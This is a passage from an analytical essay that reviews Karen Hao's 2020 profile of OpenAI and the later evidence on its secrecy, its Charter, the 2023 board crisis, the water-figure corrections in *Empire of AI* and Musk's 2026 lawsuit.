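Hao then asked what building AGI would do to the climate, a subject she had covered two months earlier in her article on the carbon emissions from training. Sutskever and Brockman agreed that data centres should be as green as possible. She said OpenAI was gambling, because it might make global warming worse before it produced the AGI that was supposed to help stop it. Brockman did not want to discuss that. He said that the whole field was advancing and society was already benefiting, and that OpenAI should judge itself by whether it kept up with that progress.

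Keeping up with rivals doesn't show whether a laboratory's gamble is a good one. To answer Hao, Brockman would have needed at least rough estimates of the emissions and of what AGI might save, and he offered neither. Nobody could have estimated the benefit with any confidence in 2019, but the emissions were easier to estimate because OpenAI knew how much computing power it was using.

### The Charter inside the company

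The profile opens with Hao's account of why OpenAI considered itself important. The argument was that existing AI was biased and fragile and concentrated power in the hands of those who could afford it, so AGI could be catastrophic without "the careful guidance of a benevolent shepherd", a role OpenAI wanted for itself. The shepherd image is Hao's, not OpenAI's, and is slightly mocking. Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020) reproduces much of this passage.

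Hao argued that OpenAI did not operate in private as it professed to in public, because competitiveness and the pressure to raise money had worn away its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. She described a company obsessed with keeping secrets, protecting its image and retaining its employees' loyalty.

Hao's firmest evidence of loyalty was an internal table of job levels. OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they followed the Charter, and the table set out what that meant. Junior technical staff had to understand and internalise the Charter, and the most senior had to uphold it, improve it and hold their colleagues to it. Brockman's interview supports the point, since he recited passages to her from memory, which Hao described as "like scripture". TNW's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) remarks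 on how often she used religious language about the Charter.

The table of job levels can support a kinder reading than Hao's. A company that did not mean its promises would be unlikely to tell its senior staff to hold one another to them. But managers decide pay, so an employee who thought managers were breaking the Charter would have to say so to the people who set their salary. The document alone does not show how this worked in practice.

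Hao also reported that employees worked long hours, talked about their jobs through meals and social events, and treated AI research as an identity. Every year they voted on when AGI would arrive, mostly as a way to bond. The answers varied widely, but half the laboratory thought AGI was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035, a forecast that looks much less eccentric now than it did in 2020. Most of the fellows in Etzioni's 2016 poll had expected superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than AGI, to take much longer. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to apply for a job at OpenAI, so the vote is better evidence of what its employees believed than of when AGI would come.

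### Publicity and secrecy

Critics accused OpenAI of using GPT-2 to get attention. They argued that the model was not dangerous enough to withhold, and that if it were, it made little sense to announce it while preventing other researchers from examining it. OpenAI told Hao that the decision had followed long internal debate and would set a precedent for more dangerous models. During her visit, she sat in on a meeting where the policy team discussed how a blog post could present the episode as a success.

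OpenAI cared about how the story looked, but its fear could still have been sincere. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but this does not prove the critics right, because few people had had access to the most capable version until then. The precedent is easier to defend than the alarm over GPT-2 itself, because a laboratory that expects to build something dangerous has a reason to practise withholding a model before it matters.

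Other evidence of image-making was unrelated to safety. OpenAI had begun a documentary about one of its projects to rival a film about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of its competitor DeepMind. It later handed the film to an independent production, which Brockman and his wife helped pay for. Hao disclosed that she had agreed to appear in it, unpaid, to explain the technology.

OpenAI had two possible motives for secrecy, safety and competition, which are hard to tell apart from outside because either would lead a company to hold back a powerful model. OpenAI had written in its Charter that it would publish less for the sake of safety, and its spokesperson referred Hao to that passage. Hao thought competition was the main reason. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 through an API, a paid service that lets outsiders use a model without receiving a copy. It has said it had both motives: the income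 would pay for its research, and it could respond to misuse more easily.

The best case for telling them apart was an OpenAI team's research on how models improve with more data and computing power. Hao reported that OpenAI kept the results secret for about six months because it considered them its main competitive advantage. It told employees and interns not to reveal them, and those who left signed nondisclosure agreements. The team posted a paper in January 2020, a month after other researchers posted similar findings.

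The results contained no model that anyone could misuse, so the fear of fake news and spam does not explain why OpenAI hid them. OpenAI was also using the results to speed up its own work, which fits Hao's account of the motive better than it fits a different safety concern, that publishing them would encourage other laboratories to race towards AGI.

Hao also described a project that was still secret. According to her anonymous sources, OpenAI was using enormous computing resources to train a system on images, text and other data, as the culmination of its previous four years of research. A small team had started the work, and the leaders expected other teams to join because they considered it the most promising way to reach AGI. Interns could not attend the company meeting where the leaders announced it. That is the only secrecy measure she described, and any company might take it with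 an unannounced product. The description matters more as evidence of strategy than of secrecy, since Amodei told Hao on the record that OpenAI ran different lines of research as a "portfolio of bets" and meant to eventually combine them into one.

### The people she met

Hao portrayed Amodei more favorably than the company. He led OpenAI's research strategy and its safety work, and had teams trying to make AI systems reflect human values, explain their decisions and learn without hurting anyone. He admitted that he had chosen these goals partly by instinct, recruiting people to work on a problem when he did not feel good about how a system might behave. Hao thought he was sincere and troubled by the possibility of failure. He told her that he wanted safety researchers with different ideas from his own, because "variation and diversity" was the only way to catch everything.

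Hao used that remark against OpenAI. At her one lunch with the employees, she chose the most diverse table in the room and found that the people there worked for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, which shared the building. A spokesperson told her that a quarter of OpenAI's more than 120 employees were women or nonbinary. Hao acknowledged that the whole field had this problem, citing an AI Now Institute finding that women made up 18 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences. Her observation was about demographic diversity, though, and Amodei had been talking about diversity of ideas. The two are related, because people harmed by a biased system may notice dangers that others miss, but a laboratory could have one without the other.

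Brockman's remarks on ethics drew more criticism. When Hao asked about critics who thought OpenAI lacked social expertise, he said that trying to "bake in everything you might possibly need" from the beginning was unlikely to succeed. Inverse took him to mean that ethics was something to add later. At OpenAI's request, the magazine later clarified that Brockman had meant nobody could solve the ethical questions at the outset, not that developers should leave them until the end. His words allow either reading, but the clarified one is more sensible and hard to dispute.

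Hao wrote that OpenAI was full of talented people who sincerely wanted to benefit humanity, and that it still had time to change. But she rejected its leaders' explanation that they had traded some of their ideals for money only because they lacked rich donors. OpenAI had also chosen to try to reach AGI first, and she thought that choice drove the hype, the secrecy and the enormous spending on computers.

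This is the most persuasive argument in the profile, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that OpenAI drifted from its principles, because the need to be at the cutting edge was in the Charter. By 2018, OpenAI had adopted a principle that required it to keep up with some of the richest companies in the world, and much of what Hao found in 2019 resulted from following it.

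## Reactions to the profile and later evidence, 2020 to 2026

Elon Musk responded to the profile in three Twitter posts the day it appeared. In one he wrote that OpenAI should be more open. In another, which the Polish technology site CentrumXP reproduced, he wrote that he had no control over OpenAI and "only very limited insight" into it, and added: "Confidence in Dario for safety is not high." He meant Dario Amodei, the research director. In the last he called for regulation of every organisation developing advanced AI, including Tesla. When asked whether national governments or a global body such as the United Nations should regulate them, he replied "both", according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk* (2020).

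Several outlets led with Musk rather than Hao's findings. Holmes, in *Elon Musk just criticized the artificial intelligence company he helped found*, reported that neither Musk nor OpenAI had immediately answered a request for comment. Its headline presented Musk's doubt about Amodei as doubt about the safety of OpenAI's technology. Inverse noted that Musk had singled out Amodei, whose intentions Hao had described rather kindly. The Next Web and Holmes also misdated Musk's 2018 departure from the board, to 2017 and 2019 respectively.

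Musk's posts add little to Hao's evidence. He admitted that he knew little about what went on inside OpenAI, and he had said that Tesla's AI teams competed with it directly.

### The case against the profile

The profile also annoyed people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken the dangers of advanced AI seriously. In an online discussion, one of them passed on the opinion of Subbarao Kambhampati, a past president of the AAAI, the association whose fellows Oren Etzioni had polled. Kambhampati, who had criticised OpenAI himself, thought the profile had the tone of a hit piece but no revelation to justify it.

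Others were angrier. One thought that Hao had set out to betray OpenAI and had gone ahead even though she found no weak points, and he advised people not to trust her in future. Another wanted critics to call the article uncharitable in public, to warn other organisations and give journalists a reason to be fairer. A milder participant suspected that an editor had sharpened the headline and the tone, and said that any organisation that lets in a reporter takes this risk. People had made the same complaint about hype against DeepMind, IBM's medical software and the makers of driverless cars, so OpenAI was hardly unusual.

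Hao had defenders in the same discussion. One agreed that her tone was harsher than her content but thought the critics were ignoring two reasonable points. The first was that the name OpenAI leads people to expect openness, and most of them will never read the Charter in which the company lowered that expectation. The second was that OpenAI had oversold its work. It had presented GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, which irritated the researchers whose respect it needed to become an authority on safety, and it had announced its Microsoft deal as if AGI were certain to follow instead of saying that it hoped so. Someone else worried that employees who treated their research as an identity were likely to burn out.

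Kambhampati was right that Hao had not uncovered a scandal. She did not report that anyone had broken a law or put the public in danger, and OpenAI had itself announced much of what she disapproved of, such as the investors and the plan to publish less. But she did reveal that OpenAI had tied pay to the Charter, had withheld its research into scaling for about six months, and was training a system it had not disclosed. The complaint about tone is partly fair, because "obsessed" is a strong word for a company that sends reporters to its press office. The comparison with DeepMind and IBM is a weak defence, because OpenAI had asked for trust on the ground that it was different from other companies.

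### Altman's email and the loss of access

Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's employees after the article came out. He called it "clearly bad", though not catastrophic, and conceded that Hao had identified a real gap between how people saw OpenAI and what it was. Hao printed passages of the email five years later in her book *Empire of AI*.

He proposed to close the gap by changing what the company told the public rather than how it worked. He considered the new corporate structure and tighter confidentiality sensible adaptations that OpenAI had made as it learned what its mission required. He thought employees should ignore the article for a few weeks, and then the company should start to emphasise that it was still committed to its original principles.

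If the changes served the mission, Altman was right that OpenAI needed a better explanation and not a new policy. But the explanation he had in mind was odd, because he wanted to stress how much had stayed the same when the public had failed to notice how much had changed. OpenAI could have corrected this misunderstanding more honestly by saying plainly that it now published less and explaining why.

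He also suggested presenting the API as a form of openness and a way to share the benefits of AI. This is partly right, because few people own computers that could run a very large model, and anyone with an account can use one through an API. But users cannot examine the model's weights or find out how OpenAI trained it, and the company can cut them off, so an API falls well short of the sharing that the founders had promised.

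Altman was most troubled that someone had leaked internal documents, and he told staff that the company had begun an investigation. Most companies would do the same, but his response shows that Hao's sources had good reason to ask for anonymity and that Altman, unlike Kambhampati, thought she had revealed something.

Hao described the email again in May 2026, in a public conversation with the journalist Carole Cadwalladr. In this version, published in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (Cadwalladr, 2026), Altman also warned that the article would affect OpenAI's fundraising and urged employees to prove the reporter wrong. He expressed no worry about fundraising in the passages printed in Hao's book. Hao introduced her spoken account with the words "basically like", so she was paraphrasing from memory, perhaps from a part of the email that she had left out of the book. The passages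 in the book are better evidence of what Altman wrote. In both versions, he wanted to avoid a public fight with the press.

OpenAI then refused to speak to Hao for three years, according to The Nation (2025). While she was working on her book, the company's communications team invited her to interview employees at the San Francisco headquarters, then withdrew the invitation. Hao told Cadwalladr that the company had "blacklisted" her, and that at first she wondered whether she had misunderstood her job. Older colleagues told her that a reporter who loses one way into a company can always find another.

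They were right, since Hao went on to interview more than 250 people for the book. But a reporter without official access relies more on people who talk without permission, and they are more likely to have a grievance. OpenAI's refusal therefore made her later work harder to do and harder for readers to assess. It also affected other journalists as the angrier effective altruists had wanted, except that fear of losing access encourages gentle coverage that isn't necessarily fair.

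### From GPT-3 to the board crisis

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and the API, its first commercial product, in June. Both fit the profile closely. GPT-3 was a bet on size, the subject of the research OpenAI had kept quiet, so Hao's report of how much the company valued that research looks right. OpenAI published a long paper about GPT-3, so it had not stopped sharing its research. But although it had eventually let the public download GPT-2, it never did so with GPT-3.

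The secret project, which Hao's sources said used images, text and other data, is harder to identify. Axios' *A new AI model draws images from text* (2021) describes two systems combining images and text that OpenAI announced on 5 January 2021. DALL-E drew pictures from written descriptions, including ones that could not have been in its training data, such as a daikon radish walking a dog. CLIP sorted pictures into whatever categories a user named.

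One or both of these may have been the project, but that is an inference. Two months after the profile, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus *When will OpenAI unveil their secret AI project?*, and 90 of them made predictions. The question closed in March 2021, after the announcement of DALL-E and CLIP, and the site eventually recorded the answer as "Ambiguous". Hao's sources had also described the project as the most promising way to AGI, which is a strong claim to make for a program that generates images. The project may have contributed to several later models. Hao's account of the strategy is better supported than any identification of the project, because the leading models now handle images and text together.

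Amodei, whom Hao had presented as sincerely worried about safety, left OpenAI at the end of 2020, within a year of her article. He founded a rival, Anthropic, with several colleagues, including Jack Clark, the policy director to whom Hao had first proposed the profile. Amodei's departure suggests that the tension she described was serious, but Anthropic's later history complicates her explanation of it. Anthropic also raised billions of dollars, sells its models through an API and keeps its best ones to itself. If people who left OpenAI over its direction ended up doing much the same, the cost of competing at the front explains more than any fault peculiar to OpenAI. Hao had recognized this when she blamed the decision to try to reach AGI first.

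In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after what Fortune (2025) called a "mass employee revolt" and a brief stint at Microsoft. Hao had by then left the magazine, worked at The Wall Street Journal and moved to The Atlantic, according to Tech Policy Press. She and Charlie Warzel wrote an account of the crisis as it unfolded. The programmer Simon Willison, summarising it in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, took it as strong support for the theory that the dismissal came from a deep disagreement over whether to sell products quickly or proceed cautiously towards AGI.

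That explanation closely matches the profile, but later reporting made it look incomplete. Fortune, drawing partly on Hao's later work, noted that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had both questioned whether Altman was suited to his job. A board can distrust a chief executive without disagreeing about the speed of product launches. Hao had written little about Altman's character in the profile, so the crisis does not confirm the profile on that point.

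The crisis is more directly relevant to what she wrote about control and loyalty. The nonprofit's board was supposed to control the capped-profit company and had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep him out once the staff and Microsoft took his side. Hao had found that employees' pay depended on their loyalty to the Charter, but four years later most of a much larger staff were loyal to Altman and opposed the board responsible for upholding the Charter.

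Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had left OpenAI, later published an account of working there that supported Hao's description of its secrecy. Gizmodo summed up the company he described as one that thrives on "ambiguity, speed, and secrecy". French-Owen also wrote that if a post about OpenAI spread widely on social media, people at the company would probably read it and take it into account. He joined long after Hao's visit, so he cannot confirm what she saw in 2019, but his account is consistent with her picture of a company preoccupied with its image.

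### *Empire of AI* and its water figures

Hao published *Empire of AI* in May 2025. In it she compares the large AI companies to colonial empires, which took other people's land, labour and resources and justified it with a civilising mission. She told Big Think that OpenAI had "not responded at all" to the book, although Altman had alluded to it on social media shortly before publication. He wrote that some books about him and OpenAI were coming out, and that the company had taken part in two, neither of them hers.

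The most damaging criticism came from outside the company. Hao had written that a data centre Google proposed to build in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed that this was impossible. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) divided her figure for the residents' annual consumption by the population and got about 0.2 litres per person per day for all uses, a tenth of what an adult needs for drinking alone.

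The cause was a mistake about units. Google had told the Chilean government that the data centre could use 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. The government document that Hao relied on for the residents gave their use in 2019 as about 5.1 million litres, but the figure was really in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 litres. In December Hao (2025) published the corrected sum:

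5,329,584,000 / 5,097,946,720 = 1.045

So the data centre could use slightly more water than all the residents, not a thousand times more. Hao took full responsibility and acknowledged that a quick check of the document's numbers would have caught the mistake.

Masley and Hao still disagree about how to estimate the data centre's water use. Masley argued that 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw under its permit, and that companies ask for far more than they expect to need. A Google site in Oregon with a similar limit used about a fifth of it. At that rate, the Chilean data centre would have used roughly a fifth as much water as the residents of Cerrillos, and added about 3 per cent to the demand on a water system that served 650,000 people. Hao declined to reduce the permitted figure, because researchers have not agreed on how much to reduce it by and companies can later ask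 for more. Amazon, for example, asked a Spanish region for 48 per cent more water at three existing sites.

Hao's corrected sentence still compares the most the data centre might take with what the residents actually used, and a reader who sees only "could use" will not know that. The Oregon figure comes from a single site in a different climate, so it is weak evidence for exactly how far below the limit actual use would fall. Still, it would have been better to give both the limit and the Oregon figure.

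Her second correction was to an estimate that AI demand could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That figure was for withdrawals, which include water that power stations take from a river and put back. The researchers who made the estimate expected only about a tenth as much to evaporate. Masley praised her for the changes the day after she announced them.

Data centres' water use still matters. Fengqi You, who studies energy systems at Cornell, told Undark (2025) that data centres are not causing a national water crisis in the United States but will be "a big problem" in places already short of water. Chile had been in drought for nearly fifteen years, and Google halted its project there after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer.

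This was the second striking environmental figure in Hao's work to turn out far too high, after the five-cars figure of 2019. She took the earlier figure from other people's research but did this division herself. The errors are a reason to check her numbers, especially the surprising ones, but they give much less reason to doubt the profile, which rests on interviews and documents and contains hardly any arithmetic.

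### The New Yorker's documents and Musk's lawsuit

Some of the best evidence about OpenAI in 2019 came out only in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The article is 16,000 words long, according to the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The reporters had obtained memos that Sutskever compiled and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei made while he worked at OpenAI. They described this material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

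Amodei's notes include an item about a Charter clause he had pushed for, under which OpenAI would help a rival that came close to AGI first. According to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation, he discovered as the 2019 Microsoft deal closed that Microsoft had received the power to veto any merger with such a rival. Microsoft could therefore already block one of the Charter's most important promises when Greg Brockman recited the Charter to Hao that August.

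Hao did not know this, but it supports her thesis better than much of what she printed, because the gap between OpenAI's public promises and its conduct was in the terms of a contract. She had often had to rely on the company's mood and manner. There is reason for some caution about Amodei's notes, since he now runs OpenAI's main competitor and had come to believe that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". But he wrote them while he was still at OpenAI, before he had a rival company to promote.

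Farrow and Marantz also reported a later case of the same kind. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to keep superintelligent AI under control. The team got 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest machines, and OpenAI later dissolved the team. Altman did not explain what had happened to the promise. He told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", and that the company would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

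Musk's lawsuit reached trial in Oakland, California, later that month. He had sued in 2024, alleging that Altman "stole a charity" by turning OpenAI into a business after Musk gave it $38 million. OpenAI's lawyers called the case "sour grapes" and suggested that he had sued only because ChatGPT was a success, according to Semafor. PBS reported that OpenAI's other founders said he had known about the company's plans all along.

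The trial lasted three weeks, and much of the testimony was about Altman's honesty. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the case, and they found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Fortune (2026). Musk called the result a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal.

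OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit, but the case ended before the jurors could consider whether the founders had misused his donations or broken their word to him, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The court therefore did not find that OpenAI had kept its founding promises. Even a full verdict would have settled a narrower question than Hao's, because a company can honour its agreements with a donor and still be much less open than it tells the public it is.

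Musk's posts about the profile could have helped either side on the question of timing. Hao had discussed the capped-profit company at length, so by February 2020 Musk had every reason to know that OpenAI was no longer simply a charity. But he had also written, four years before he sued, that he had very little insight into what OpenAI was doing.
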